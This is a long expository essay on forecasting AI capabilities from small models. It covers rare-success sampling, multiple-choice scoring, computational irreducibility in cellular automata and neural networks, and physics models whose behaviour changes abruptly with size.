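### Looking for rare successes

Forecasters can get a better measurement by keeping the strict score and letting the model try many more times. A model that succeeds once in about 1,000 attempts has a 91% chance of failing all of the first 100, and it needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. In 10,000 attempts it will succeed about ten times, which is enough for a rough estimate of its success rate. The forecaster can then take the tenth root of 0.001 to find the model's chance of getting one token right, about 0.5. A score of zero out of 100 would not reliably distinguish this model from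 one with a 0.7 chance per token.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a testing method called PassUntil. A program samples up to about 100,000 answers to a question, stopping once one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. The researchers found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that would score zero on an ordinary test.

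They expected the success rate to follow the formula exp(−c/Nᵅ), where N is again the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. This follows from the formula for loss if the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero at the same rate. They fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. Their most accurate forecast, for a set of programming problems, was 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. For this forecast, they fitted each problem separately and used the loss on correct answers to help with the hardest ones. With a single fit to the whole set, they predicted 6.55%.

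Their other forecasts were less exact. For guessing film titles from emoji, often cited as an emergent ability, they predicted 0.31% and the model got 0.26%. The larger model also had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit. The experiment therefore shows that scores near zero can contain useful information, but not how far ahead they can be used to forecast.

Forecasters can also predict the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, this chance is about 63% when k is 1,000. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that increasing k removed the irreducible error from the fitted law and made the improvement with compute steeper. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted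 one formula relating success on programming tests to both compute and k. But one success in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked, which is easy for a program with automatic tests and much harder for medical advice.

### Multiple-choice tests

Repeated sampling doesn't help much with multiple-choice tests. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which can hide a small improvement.

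*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces another, deeper problem to the wrong options on multiple-choice tests. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, it gets the question right. If it gives one of the wrong options 0.5 instead, it gets the question wrong, even though the correct option still has 0.4. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore also has to know how the probability of each wrong option will change.

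A larger model can do worse on a multiple-choice question than a smaller one even though its loss on the correct answer is lower. Models usually give most of their probability to text that isn't among the options, so the correct option and a wrong one can both gain probability. A small model might give the correct option 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger one gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model then gets the question wrong, although it gives the correct answer twice as much probability.

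The researchers measured this in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm of the correct option's probability. The share fell to 40% when they counted only the probability that the model gave to the available options, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

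Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifts of probability between wrong options don't cancel out in the score. The Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used as a smoother alternative in 2023, didn't restore the link with compute either.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues, gives another reason to distrust the Brier score here. Suppose the correct option is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. A model that always gives A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% has a much better score of 0.75, since lower is better. Yet neither model has learned anything about the questions, and both would get a quarter of them right. Smooth progress on the Brier score can therefore come partly from a model learning to be less confident.

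A forecaster could try to fit a separate trend to the probability of every option of every question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, which gives this approach some support. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knew whether such trends would hold for larger models.

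### What a smooth loss leaves open

Better tuning can make forecasts of the loss more accurate, and finer testing can reveal weak abilities, but neither lets forecasters predict which new abilities will come with a lower loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one ability may affect very little of that text. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, cutting the loss on those tokens from 2 to 0 lowers the average loss by only 0.0002, so a model could learn arithmetic without any visible change in its loss curve.

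A smooth curve may consist of sudden changes. Suppose that models acquire 1,000 skills, each abruptly and at a different model size. Their average loss would then fall in 1,000 small steps, which would look like a smooth decline when plotted together. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo discuss a hypothesis of this kind by Michaud and colleagues, in which networks learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill and can do a task once they have all the pieces it requires.

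The ten-token argument assumes that the chance of getting a token right on the task rises smoothly. The experiments support this for arithmetic, but the scaling law for the average loss doesn't establish it for other tasks. In Quanta Magazine's coverage of the work, other scientists said it didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Hu, Liu and colleagues found that some tasks didn't follow their formula. They tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. In five of them, success rates rose increasingly faster than the formula predicted. In the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts.

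The researchers suggested that this happens because a network may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which works better in small models while the other improves faster and eventually overtakes it. A curve based on this idea fitted their results well, although they did not look for the mechanisms inside the networks. They also proved that if a task requires several steps of reasoning and success on each step follows the formula, success on the whole task should slow down compared with the formula, because the hardest step becomes the bottleneck. The need for several steps therefore would not explain the results. If the two-mechanism explanation is right, a forecaster could measure a small model's success rate very precisely and still learn only about the mechanism that a larger model will no longer rely on.

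## Whether results about automata apply to neural networks

If computational irreducibility limits forecasts of AI capabilities, better measurements of small models will not remove that limit. But the proofs concern Rule 110 and similar machines, so they are relevant to these forecasts only if they also apply to neural networks and to the questions that forecasters ask about them.

Results about automata apply to some neural networks. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows how to write any cellular automaton as a convolutional network, which applies the same small calculation at every position in a grid. A network that contains Rule 110's table and is run repeatedly on its own output is therefore as universal as Rule 110. Language models differ from such a network in several ways that affect the argument.

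### A single pass and an unlimited memory

Most language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and produces a probability for each possible next token. For a given model and prompt, the number of operations in one pass is fixed in advance, so any question about the result is decidable by running the model.

Undecidability needs a process with no limit on its length. A model comes closer to this when it writes a long text, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro can simulate a universal Turing machine in this way. They converted a machine with 15 states into 2,027 rules, each giving the one or two symbols to write after reading a particular pair of symbols. They put the rules in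 a prompt and checked that the model applied every one correctly.

The result holds under conditions that ordinary use of a chatbot doesn't meet:

- The model always chooses the most probable token, and nothing else about its output is random.
- It sees the rules and just two symbols from a long string. Its answer goes on the end of the string, and its view then moves along by one symbol.
- The string can grow forever. Sixteen of the rules write two symbols instead of one, and without them the string would always keep its original length.

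A deterministic process that rewrites a string of fixed length must eventually halt or loop, because the string can take only finitely many forms. The same is true of a model that always outputs the most probable token and whose input is only the latest 1,000 tokens of its own text. Whether the model will ever stop is therefore decidable, though finding out by running it could take longer than anyone could wait.

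Universality also has little to do with ability. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, in effect a table of which symbols follow which, can be universal under the same conditions. They conjecture that almost every language model is a universal computer while its parameters are still random, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. If they are right, universality can't explain why a large trained model can do sums that a small one can't, since both were universal before training.

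### What a training run would settle

Whether a model will pass a given test is decidable, because its training run has a planned end, after which one can give it the test. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, concerns programs that may run forever, so it does not apply to this question.

Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code completely specify a neural network and its training, so there is no gap between theory and reality as there is in physics, where equations may not match the real object. Prediction is still hard in practice because the network may have trillions of parameters and its data are too messy for the neat assumptions mathematicians need.

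Running the system would not be enough to answer a question with no limit on size, such as whether models trained by a certain recipe will ever pass a test, however large they get. Training larger and larger models could show that the answer is yes, but never that it is no. Developers usually ask about the next model, for which they have a budget, so they care about how much a forecast costs.

Even if training is irreducible, it may be possible to forecast the result with much less computation. Irreducibility allows savings by a constant factor, such as a forecast that uses 1% of the computation of a training run. For a model like GPT-3, the forecast would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations instead of 3 × 10²³. This saving would be very useful to a developer, even though it has little bearing on the theoretical question of how computation grows with the number of steps.

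### A later step or a larger system

Irreducibility concerns the later steps of one system, but a larger model is a different system from the small one tested. According to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), irreducibility applies even to a single machine with a fixed input, whereas a complexity class such as P describes a problem with many possible inputs.

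To ask about automata what a capability forecaster asks about models, one could run a rule on small rings of cells (rows whose two ends are joined) and try to predict what it will do on a larger ring. Rule 90, in which a cell turns black if exactly one neighbour is black, shows how badly this can go. Here is what happens when the ring starts with one black cell:

| Cells in the ring | Result |
|---|---|
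| 15 | From step 1, the pattern repeats every 15 steps forever |
| 16 | Every cell is white from step 8 onwards |
| 17 | From step 1, the pattern repeats every 15 steps forever |

On the ring of 16 cells, every other cell is black at step 7. Each cell's two neighbours then match in colour, so every cell turns white at step 8. The pattern dies out whenever the number of cells is a power of two, so it would also die out in tests on rings of 4 and 8 cells, but not in tests on rings of 9 to 15.

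Rule 90 is one of the easiest automata to predict over time, yet adding one cell to the ring can completely change the outcome. Nobody knows a shortcut for predicting individual cells in Rule 30, but if coin tosses set the starting colours, half the cells will be black on average in a ring of any size, at least until influences have had time to travel all the way round. Predicting an automaton's behaviour over time can therefore be easy when predicting it across sizes is hard, and vice versa.

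A larger AI model also has more parameters, so a closer match would be a machine with a larger rule table, chosen because it does a task well. Wolfram's survey of Turing machines that add 1 is close to this. One could try to use the machines with two, three and four states to predict how late the first error can occur in a machine with five states. The answer depends on how the whole family changes with size, so knowing that one four-state machine is irreducible would not help.

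### Systems chosen for a purpose

Cook's proof uses carefully arranged starting rows, whereas training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. That adjustment might make trained networks more regular than the automata in the theorems, although Wolfram argues that training succeeds by using whatever irreducible computation happens to fit.

Some of the evidence for regularity comes from Wolfram's own work. In *What's Special about Life?*, he studies cellular automata whose rules evolve towards a goal, and argues that simple goals push them into pockets of reducibility. The 2018 work on convolutional networks also found regularity. When the researchers trained several very wide networks on the same automaton, training went almost identically each time, and the networks developed common patterns in their structure. Similar regularity in large language models would help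 forecasters, but the networks in this study had a much simpler task.

Training also selects only for what it measures. In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) found that networks could do equally well in training and then behave very differently. They used looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and had them apply the block once for each step of Rule 30. They trained the networks to start from a row of 64 cells and produce the row between 1 and 12 steps later, and scored only that final row.

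The plain version learned all 12 steps. When the researchers let it continue, it got at least 95% of rows completely right only up to a step between 18 and 31, depending on the run. A version that differed only in that it shrank its internal state by a tenth between passes got 99.6% of rows completely right at step 60.

The change worked because it made small errors die out faster. After a slight disturbance, the altered network halved the error in 6 passes, while the plain one needed 39. Testing both versions only on the first 12 steps would have shown no difference in their scores, but measuring how they responded to a small disturbance might have distinguished them.

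### Exact states and average scores

The theorems about Rule 110 concern exact states, but a capability score is usually an average, which can stay the same when the details change.

The details of a trained network are sensitive to tiny changes. Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one starting parameter by about 0.0000000001 can have as much effect as replacing all of them with new random values. Tiny rounding differences between computers could therefore cause two training runs to end with different parameters, but this matters to a forecaster only if their scores also differ.

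Whether results about automata apply to a neural network can depend on the network's design. Kavuncu and Hafez trained each design five times from different random starting parameters. In six designs with a shrinking internal state, all 30 runs still got at least 95% of rows right at step 60. In a seventh, which combined the shrinking state with a mechanism for controlling each update, only two of the five runs reached that accuracy.

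The average score for that seventh design was about 41%, which describes none of the runs well. A forecaster could ignore the starting parameters for the first six designs, but even knowing the seventh's exact average would not be enough to predict its next run. Averaging over questions does not remove this kind of uncertainty, because a developer will usually train only one very large model.

### Transformers that try to jump ahead

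Complexity theory gives some reason to doubt that a neural network could find a shortcut people have missed for predicting an automaton. A transformer does many operations at once in each layer, but it has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass contains few steps that depend on one another. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) concludes that such a pass can't solve P-complete problems, which include predicting Rule 110, for long enough inputs, though it may solve them for short ones.

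The conclusion depends on an unproved conjecture. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) notes that nobody has proved there is a problem solvable in polynomial time that such a network cannot solve. The limit also applies only to a single pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer can solve P-complete problems if it writes down intermediate steps and reads them back.

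Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, writing that finding a cell's state in Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which leaves room for smaller speed-ups. They add that their argument covers only the worst case and that an approximate answer may be good enough in practice.

Experiments have so far found no sign of a general shortcut. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) gave transformers ten successive rows of 20 cells and had them predict a later row. Each cell's next colour depended on five cells, rather than the three used in elementary automata, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. The test rules had not appeared in training, so the transformer had to infer each rule from the rows it was given.

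Burtsev's transformer predicted 96% of cells correctly in the next row of a cellular automaton. Its accuracy fell to 80% when it had to skip one row, and to below 75% when it had to skip two or three. When Burtsev supplied the rule, the transformer was almost perfect one and two steps ahead but still got only about 75% of cells right at three and four, so working out the rule wasn't the main problem.

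Adding layers helped. In another version of the experiment, the transformer had to predict all of the next four rows at once:

| Steps ahead | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 |

Each additional step required two or three more layers, as one would expect if the transformer computed the steps one after another in its layers. With a shortcut, the number of layers needed would grow much more slowly than the number of steps.

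*Beyond Memorization* (2025) used a similar task with a stricter score, which counted a row as correct only if every cell was right. A four-layer transformer scored 95% one step ahead, 40% two steps ahead and less than 25% three or four steps ahead. Making the network wider barely helped. Adding layers helped more, but even 16 layers were not enough to predict four steps ahead reliably. When the researchers trained the transformer to write out each intermediate row, it scored over 90% at every distance from one to four steps.

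They also turned the task into a game for language models, in which seven friends sit round a table and a hidden rule determines who raises a hand in each round. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can reason in writing before it answers, scored about 72% when predicting the next round and 69% when predicting four rounds ahead. The language models tested did worse on rules from Wolfram's classes 3 and 4 than on simpler ones.

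Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, gave a four-layer network several rows of 24 cells and asked it for the first cell of each row after 32 steps of Rule 110. The network had to process each row before losing access to it. With one pass over each row, its accuracy was about 10%, close to guessing. Two passes raised it to about 20%, and three or four to above 30%.

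These experiments don't rule out that some network could find a shortcut. Burtsev drew rules at random from billions of possibilities, so a shortcut that works only for a few special rules, like the one for Rule 90, would hardly have improved the score. The networks were also small, and longer training might have improved their results.

The theory about how hard automata are to predict still helped people forecast what a neural network would be able to do. It suggests that widening a transformer will not let it jump many steps ahead in Rule 110, and that extra layers, repeated passes or written steps are more likely to help. The experimental results are consistent with this.

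### Networks that run the steps

Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained neural cellular automata, in which a small network computes each cell's next state from its neighbourhood. After every step, a program rounds the result to a definite symbol, so small numerical errors can't build up. Wei did not try to predict later states without computing the steps in between.

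One of these networks learned to add binary numbers. It had 99 parameters and trained on 16-digit numbers for about 24 seconds. It then added million-digit numbers without error.

The network needed only 22 steps to add random million-digit binary numbers because carries rarely travel far in such sums, not because it found a shortcut. Carrying is the slow part of addition, and a carry moves one place per step. In random binary numbers, each place has a one-half chance of passing a carry on, so the chance of a carry travelling through 20 particular places in a row is about one in a million. A million-digit sum will probably contain only one or two runs that long.

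When Wei chose a sum in which the carry had to cross the whole number (a row of 1s plus 1), the network took 1,000,001 steps. Computer engineers use faster circuits for addition, which work out what happens to a carry across pairs of places, then groups of four, eight and so on, and would need only a few dozen rounds for a million digits. Wei's network learned to carry out the ordinary procedure without mistakes, but it could not have found the faster method because its design lets information move only one place at a time.

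Another of the networks learned the eight-entry table that defines Rule 110. Wei trained it on the correct next steps for rows of 32 cells, and it then predicted single steps without error on rows of up to 1,000 cells. To find a row a million steps ahead, it would still have to run a million steps.

Kavuncu and Hafez tested more directly whether their looped transformers were running Rule 30. They disturbed a network's internal state strongly enough to change some of the cells. A wrong row can never lead back to the correct later rows, so they checked whether the network would start applying Rule 30 correctly to the wrong row. In the six designs that had done best, between 52% and 94% of the damaged runs did so, compared with about 8% in the plain version. The successful networks had learned something close to the rule itself and could apply it to the altered rows.

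If Wei's Rule 110 network has an unlimited row of cells to work on, Cook's theorem applies to it, so some questions about its output are undecidable. Yet its score on a test of predicting Rule 110 is easy to forecast, because it will be 100% for rows of any length and any number of steps if the network is allowed one pass per step. A single test row containing all eight three-cell patterns is enough to establish this.

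A system can therefore have irreducible outputs and a completely predictable capability. The forecast is reliable because the same eight-entry table fully determines the automaton's output at every length. Nobody has found a comparable mechanism in a language model that explains, for example, its ability to find flaws in software, so a forecaster has to rely on evidence that small and large models work in similar ways.

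## Whether small systems always show signs of what larger ones will do

Forecasting from small models assumes that they already show some trace of what a larger one will do. One such trace is the rare correct answer that appears when researchers sample a small language model thousands of times. Some systems show no trace at small sizes. A program that switches its output when it reaches a thousand parts is an example, though a slightly contrived one, because its rule contains that number. Physicists have designed less obvious examples, in which every part follows the same rule, interacts only with its neighbours, and has no access to the total number of parts.

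### A material that changes at a certain size

Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues describe several models of this kind in *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015). Each is a square grid of particles called spins. A spin in these models has from 4 to 10 basic states and, as a quantum object, can also be in a combination of them. Each model's rule gives an energy to every arrangement of neighbouring spins. A very cold grid settles into its ground state, the arrangement with the lowest total energy.

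Up to a threshold size, the ground state is classical. Every spin is in one definite basic state, and one could draw the whole grid as a coloured pattern. On any larger grid, the ground state is that of the Toric Code, a well-known quantum model in which the spins are entangled with one another. It has several ground states, and no measurement on a small region can tell them apart. The threshold rises quickly with the number of basic states:

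| Basic states per spin | Largest grid with a classical ground state |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 2 |
| 6 | 15 × 15 |
| 7 | 84 × 84 |
| 8 | 420 × 420 |
| 9 | about 33 million spins on a side |
| 10 | about 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ spins on a side |

For example, in the version with seven basic states, two states belong to the Toric Code and the other five act as colours. The spins sit on the edges of square tiles, and the rule adds energy for any tile or corner whose colours are not on an approved list. The only pattern that satisfies the whole list has three kinds of row, in which the colours repeat every 3, 4 and 7 tiles. The cycles of 3 and 4 end together at column 12, and those of 4 and 7 at column 28, but all three first end together at column 84. A combination of colours appears there for the first time, and the rule puts a penalty of 2 on it.

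The pattern's corner also lowers its energy by 1, so its energy is −1 on any grid up to 84 by 84. On a larger grid the penalty always applies, and the lowest classical energy jumps to at least 1. The researchers scaled the Toric Code so that its lowest energies lie between 0 and 0.5, and they added energy to any state that mixes the two kinds on one grid. The classical pattern therefore has the lowest energy on grids up to 84 by 84, and the Toric Code does on larger ones.

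Physicists would normally expect some warning of such a change. A common one is a shrinking spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a system from its ground state to the next level. In these models the gap stays the same up to the threshold. The strengths of the interactions show no sign of the threshold either. One could easily build a similar model with some interactions about 1/N² as strong as the rest, but anyone who saw so small a number in the rule could guess that something would happen near size N.

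The change at column 84 is predictable from the rule, or from unusual experiments on small grids, but not from watching what small grids do when left alone. Someone who measured every colour on a 30 by 30 grid would notice the cycles of 3, 4 and 7, and could work out that they meet at column 84. But the measurements would give no reason to expect a change there, because the penalised combination has never appeared. Anyone who can read the rule will find the penalty listed and can calculate the threshold in a minute. An experimenter could also discover the penalty by forcing a few neighbouring spins into every possible arrangement and measuring the energy of each.

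### Thresholds that nobody can calculate

For nine or more basic states, the researchers used a different pattern, whose tiles record the steps of a Turing machine. When the machine halts, the pattern cannot continue without a penalty, so any grid large enough to contain the whole run must include one. One machine with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. The tiles record its tape diagonally, which divides the length by about 1.4 and gives the threshold of 33 million.

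The thresholds in this construction grow faster than any computable function as the number of basic states increases. No formula can therefore determine a safe size for every rule, just as no formula can determine how far to test Wolfram's adding machines of every size.

The idea grew out of a stronger result in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, where Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such grid, whether its rule produces a spectral gap as the grid grows without limit. In a gapped material, the energy difference between the ground state and the next level stays above a fixed minimum, however large the material gets. In a gapless one, the energy levels above the ground state merge into a continuum as the material grows.

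Their proof uses a set of tiles that force a pattern of squares with sides of 4, 16, 64 and so on. The ground state encodes the same computation along one edge of every square, carried as far as the edge's length allows. If the computation halts, every square large enough to contain the whole run adds a small, fixed amount of energy. A bigger grid contains more of these squares, and their combined energy eventually exceeds that of a plain, unentangled arrangement. A gap of size 1 then opens. If the computation never halts, the gap never opens. An algorithm that could tell the two kinds of material apart would therefore solve the halting problem.

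A physicist who simulated larger and larger grids of the halting kind would see stronger and stronger signs that the material was gapless, until at some size a gap suddenly appeared. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that no method of extrapolating from finite sizes works in general. This rules out a method that works for every rule, but one can still compute how any particular grid of a given size behaves.

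*Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams* (Bausch, Cubitt and Watson, 2021) reduced the worry that such a material would need its properties set to impossibly exact values. It presents a model with a single adjustable number, comparable to the strength of a magnetic field. A phase diagram maps how a material behaves at each setting. In this model, whether a Turing machine halts on input 3 determines the behaviour just above the setting 0.125. If the machine never halts, the material is gapped at every setting from 0.125 up to 0.1875. If it halts, the material is gapless over an interval that also starts at 0.125 but may be shorter. The uncomputable part of the diagram therefore consists of whole intervals, not just isolated points.

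Coarse-graining doesn't solve the problem. Physicists often study a large system by repeatedly removing fine detail and tracking how its description changes, a technique called renormalisation. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (2021) applies this to the undecidable grid model. Two almost identical materials can stay almost identical through an uncomputably large number of rounds of coarse-graining and then abruptly diverge. In a chaotic system, the difference would grow exponentially from the start, so an observer could see it growing.

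### Contrived models and natural ones

Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial". They did not calculate how many basic states each spin needs, but say an estimate would certainly involve large exponentials. Bausch and colleagues describe the undecidable models as "extremely contrived and artificial". Their own models need far fewer states, but they also designed these to change at a threshold. They think similar behavior is unlikely in the systems physicists usually simulate.

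They checked that the effect would survive above absolute zero. Below a certain temperature, measurements on a grid smaller than the threshold would match the classical pattern to within about one part in a million. That temperature depends on the spectral gap. For a gap equivalent to 100 kelvin, it would be 4.3 kelvin with seven basic states and about 0.0006 kelvin with ten. For the patterns with repeating rows, they also proved that an infinitely large grid approaches the Toric Code as it cools. Both phases survive weak disturbances to the rule, although how large a disturbance the classical phase can tolerate depends on the threshold.

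Undecidability looks more delicate, since a small change to the system can remove it in at least one case. In 2020 physicists extended the spectral gap proof to a single row of spins, which special marker spins divide into segments. A segment just long enough for the Turing machine to halt lowers the row's energy very slightly, and a long row has room for many such segments, so the reductions add up. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, added a small energy penalty to every marker. However small the penalty, it exceeds the reduction from any segment beyond some length, so a machine that needs more room than that to halt no longer affects the row's behavior. One can calculate this length from the size of the penalty, test every row up to that length, and know how all longer rows will behave.

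The segment needn't be long. The bonus for a segment of w spins is at most 1/2^(2^w) in the model's units, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for six spins, so a penalty of one trillionth per marker outweighs it. A slight imperfection therefore turns a problem that no algorithm can solve into one with a guaranteed method of extrapolation.

Nobody knows whether the same is true of the two-dimensional grid. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia doubt that such a simple change would disrupt it, because its nested squares form a much more rigid structure. The evidence so far suggests that thresholds that can't be computed may depend on unrealistic precision, while ordinary abrupt thresholds like the one at 84 don't.

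Physicists can also be unsure how to extrapolate for natural materials. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a magnet whose spins sit on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners. Large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence that the magnet has a spectral gap. Later simulations on infinitely long cylinders found signs that it has none, and the question is still open.

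Xu and colleagues also show that small systems can sometimes support a guarantee without any extrapolation. Their method checks whether any consistent set of measurements on a small patch is compatible with a gap of a certain size. If none is, the infinite material can't have a gap that large. Using patches of up to 45 spins, they found that the kagome magnet's gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbouring spins. Large enough patches bring this upper limit arbitrarily close to the true value. But Xu and colleagues proved that no general method can produce lower limits that converge on the true value, and that nobody can calculate in advance how large a patch will be needed.

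### A simple automaton that misled its simulators

Bootstrap percolation is much simpler than these spin models, and nobody designed it to hide how large systems behave. It is a cellular automaton on a square of L by L cells. Each cell starts infected with probability p, and a healthy cell becomes infected once at least two of its neighbours are. The critical p is how large p must be for the infection to fill the whole square. It is smaller for larger squares, because only one patch has to be dense enough to start spreading. As L grows, the critical p multiplied by the natural logarithm of L approaches a constant.

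People used simulations to estimate the constant. For a modified version, in which a cell needs an infected neighbour both in its row and in its column, they got 0.47, give or take 0.02. The exact value is π²/6, or about 1.64, so a very large square needs about 3.5 times as much initial infection as estimated. *The Metastability Threshold for Modified Bootstrap Percolation in d Dimensions* attributes such errors to extremely slow convergence. In *Slow Convergence in Bootstrap Percolation*, Gravner and Holroyd (2007) proved that the modified model is still at least 1% away from its limit when L is 10³⁰⁰⁰.

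The simulated values changed in the right direction without an abrupt threshold, but too slowly for anyone to identify their limit. Hartarsky and Teixeira (2024), in *Locality approach to the bootstrap percolation paradox*, write that rigorous results overturned each simulation-based forecast in turn. They finally reconciled the simulations with the rigorous results by using recent mathematics that links the model to a more local version of itself. The small squares had contained useful information, but people needed a theory to know which curve to fit.

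Developers rarely care about a system's behavior in the limit of infinite size. A physical system might contain 10²⁰ particles, which is too many to simulate but possibly too few for the limiting value to be a good guide. A forecaster who relied on the theorem at that size could also be wrong.

### An outcome that becomes readable late

Prediction can also fail when the system's size is fixed. In 2026, a group of biophysicists simulated a cellular automaton based on cells that communicate by secreting two kinds of molecule. Each cell secretes either a little or a lot of each, which gives it four possible states, and it updates its state according to the concentrations around it. The rule is deterministic, and every run starts from a random mixture of states on a 14 by 14 grid with opposite edges joined. After hundreds or even tens of thousands of steps, the grid ends up static or filled with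 either straight travelling waves or spirals.

The outcome is very sensitive to the starting grid. The researchers took one starting grid and ran it 588 more times, each time with one randomly chosen cell changed. The grid has 196 cells, each with three alternative states, so 588 such changes are possible. About half of the 588 runs led to a different type of outcome.

They then used machine learning to predict only whether the grid would end up static or moving. They ran a million simulations and trained six kinds of predictor, from logistic regression to convolutional networks, on up to 850,000 of them. None did better than chance, and more training data didn't help. Chance here means a score of 50%, with both outcomes weighted equally. Without that weighting, always guessing "moving" would score about 73%, because that is the share of runs that ended in movement.

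The researchers eventually found what decides the outcome by drawing the four states as arrows pointing right, up, left and down. Around certain spots, which they called vortices, the arrows make a full turn, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Vortices form within about 20 steps and then wander. When a clockwise one meets an anticlockwise one, both disappear. The grid becomes static or forms straight waves if all the vortices disappear, but if a pair survives, it produces spirals.

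Even the vortices can't be used to predict the outcome until late in the run, because a pair can wander for thousands of steps before the two either meet or settle into a spiral. The best clue is the chains of same-state cells connecting the last two vortices. Because the edges of the grid are joined, a chain can loop all the way round it. On a larger grid of 26 by 26 cells, these loops typically vanished hundreds of steps before the last pair did in runs that became static, but only tens of steps before in runs that formed straight waves. In runs that ended in spirals, the average number of loops stayed near one, and the spirals appeared without this kind of warning.

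This experiment is only indirectly relevant to forecasts from small AI models because the predictors had to work from the beginning of a run, not from a smaller grid. Some features of the automaton also seem quite regular across sizes. The researchers replaced the vortices with particles that move at random and vanish in pairs when they collide. This much simpler model closely matched the time until the last pair disappeared on grids from 14 to 20 cells wide, although the outcome of any single run remained unpredictable.

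The predictors' failure also does not prove that a shortcut is impossible. The starting grid fully determines the outcome, and anyone can find it by running the automaton. Whether a grid has an odd or even number of black cells is just as sensitive, since changing any one cell changes the answer. Standard learning methods often do no better than chance on that problem too, but a person who knows what to look for can count the cells. The biophysicists accept that they have not established computational irreducibility.

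### From constructed examples to trained networks

The spin models are counterexamples to any general guarantee that small systems show signs of what larger ones will do. A system can behave well at every size tested, have a constant spectral gap and follow the same rule at every size, and still behave differently at the next size. Anyone who claims that small AI models must show signs of every ability a larger one will have therefore needs an argument specific to neural networks.

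The Toric Code arrangement is also possible on a small grid, but it has a higher energy there than the classical pattern, so a cold grid is almost never in it. It takes over when the classical pattern's energy becomes too high. Hu, Liu and colleagues' idea of two competing mechanisms in a language model has the same form. If it is right, a small model might occasionally show traces of the mechanism that wins later, and a patient tester could find them. But the tester could not tell from the traces alone at what size that mechanism takes over.

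There are also reasons to expect small trained networks to be a better guide to large ones than these small grids are to large grids. Bausch and colleagues chose a penalty that would stay hidden until column 84, whereas nobody designs a training procedure to conceal an ability until a certain size. Training also involves a lot of randomness, and at least in the single row of spins, a small disturbance was enough to restore a reliable way to extrapolate. Neither reason is proof, and neither shows how often a network will change abruptly. People can estimate that only by making forecasts from small networks and comparing them with what large ones do.

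## How well small models have predicted the capabilities of larger ones

The Delphi language models, built to study scaling, share one training recipe and range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations of training compute. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a forecast of the largest model's loss from models that each used at most 1/333 of its compute. The method uses machine learning to correct a standard scaling law, and the forecast was off by only 0.032.

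The same model's abilities were harder to predict. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) report that no Delphi model trained with less than 10²² operations got more than about 2% right on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The largest model got 25.9%. When they fitted an ordinary curve to the models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, it underestimated the largest model's score by 13 percentage points. Including models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

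### How often scores follow a simple curve

Many forecasters assume that, after a simple transformation of the loss, a task score will lie on a straight line. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this against another group's published results for 46 tasks. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 went wrong in five different ways:

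- Larger models did worse.
- Scores rose and then fell, or the reverse.
- Scores improved, but with a great deal of scatter.
- There was no visible trend.
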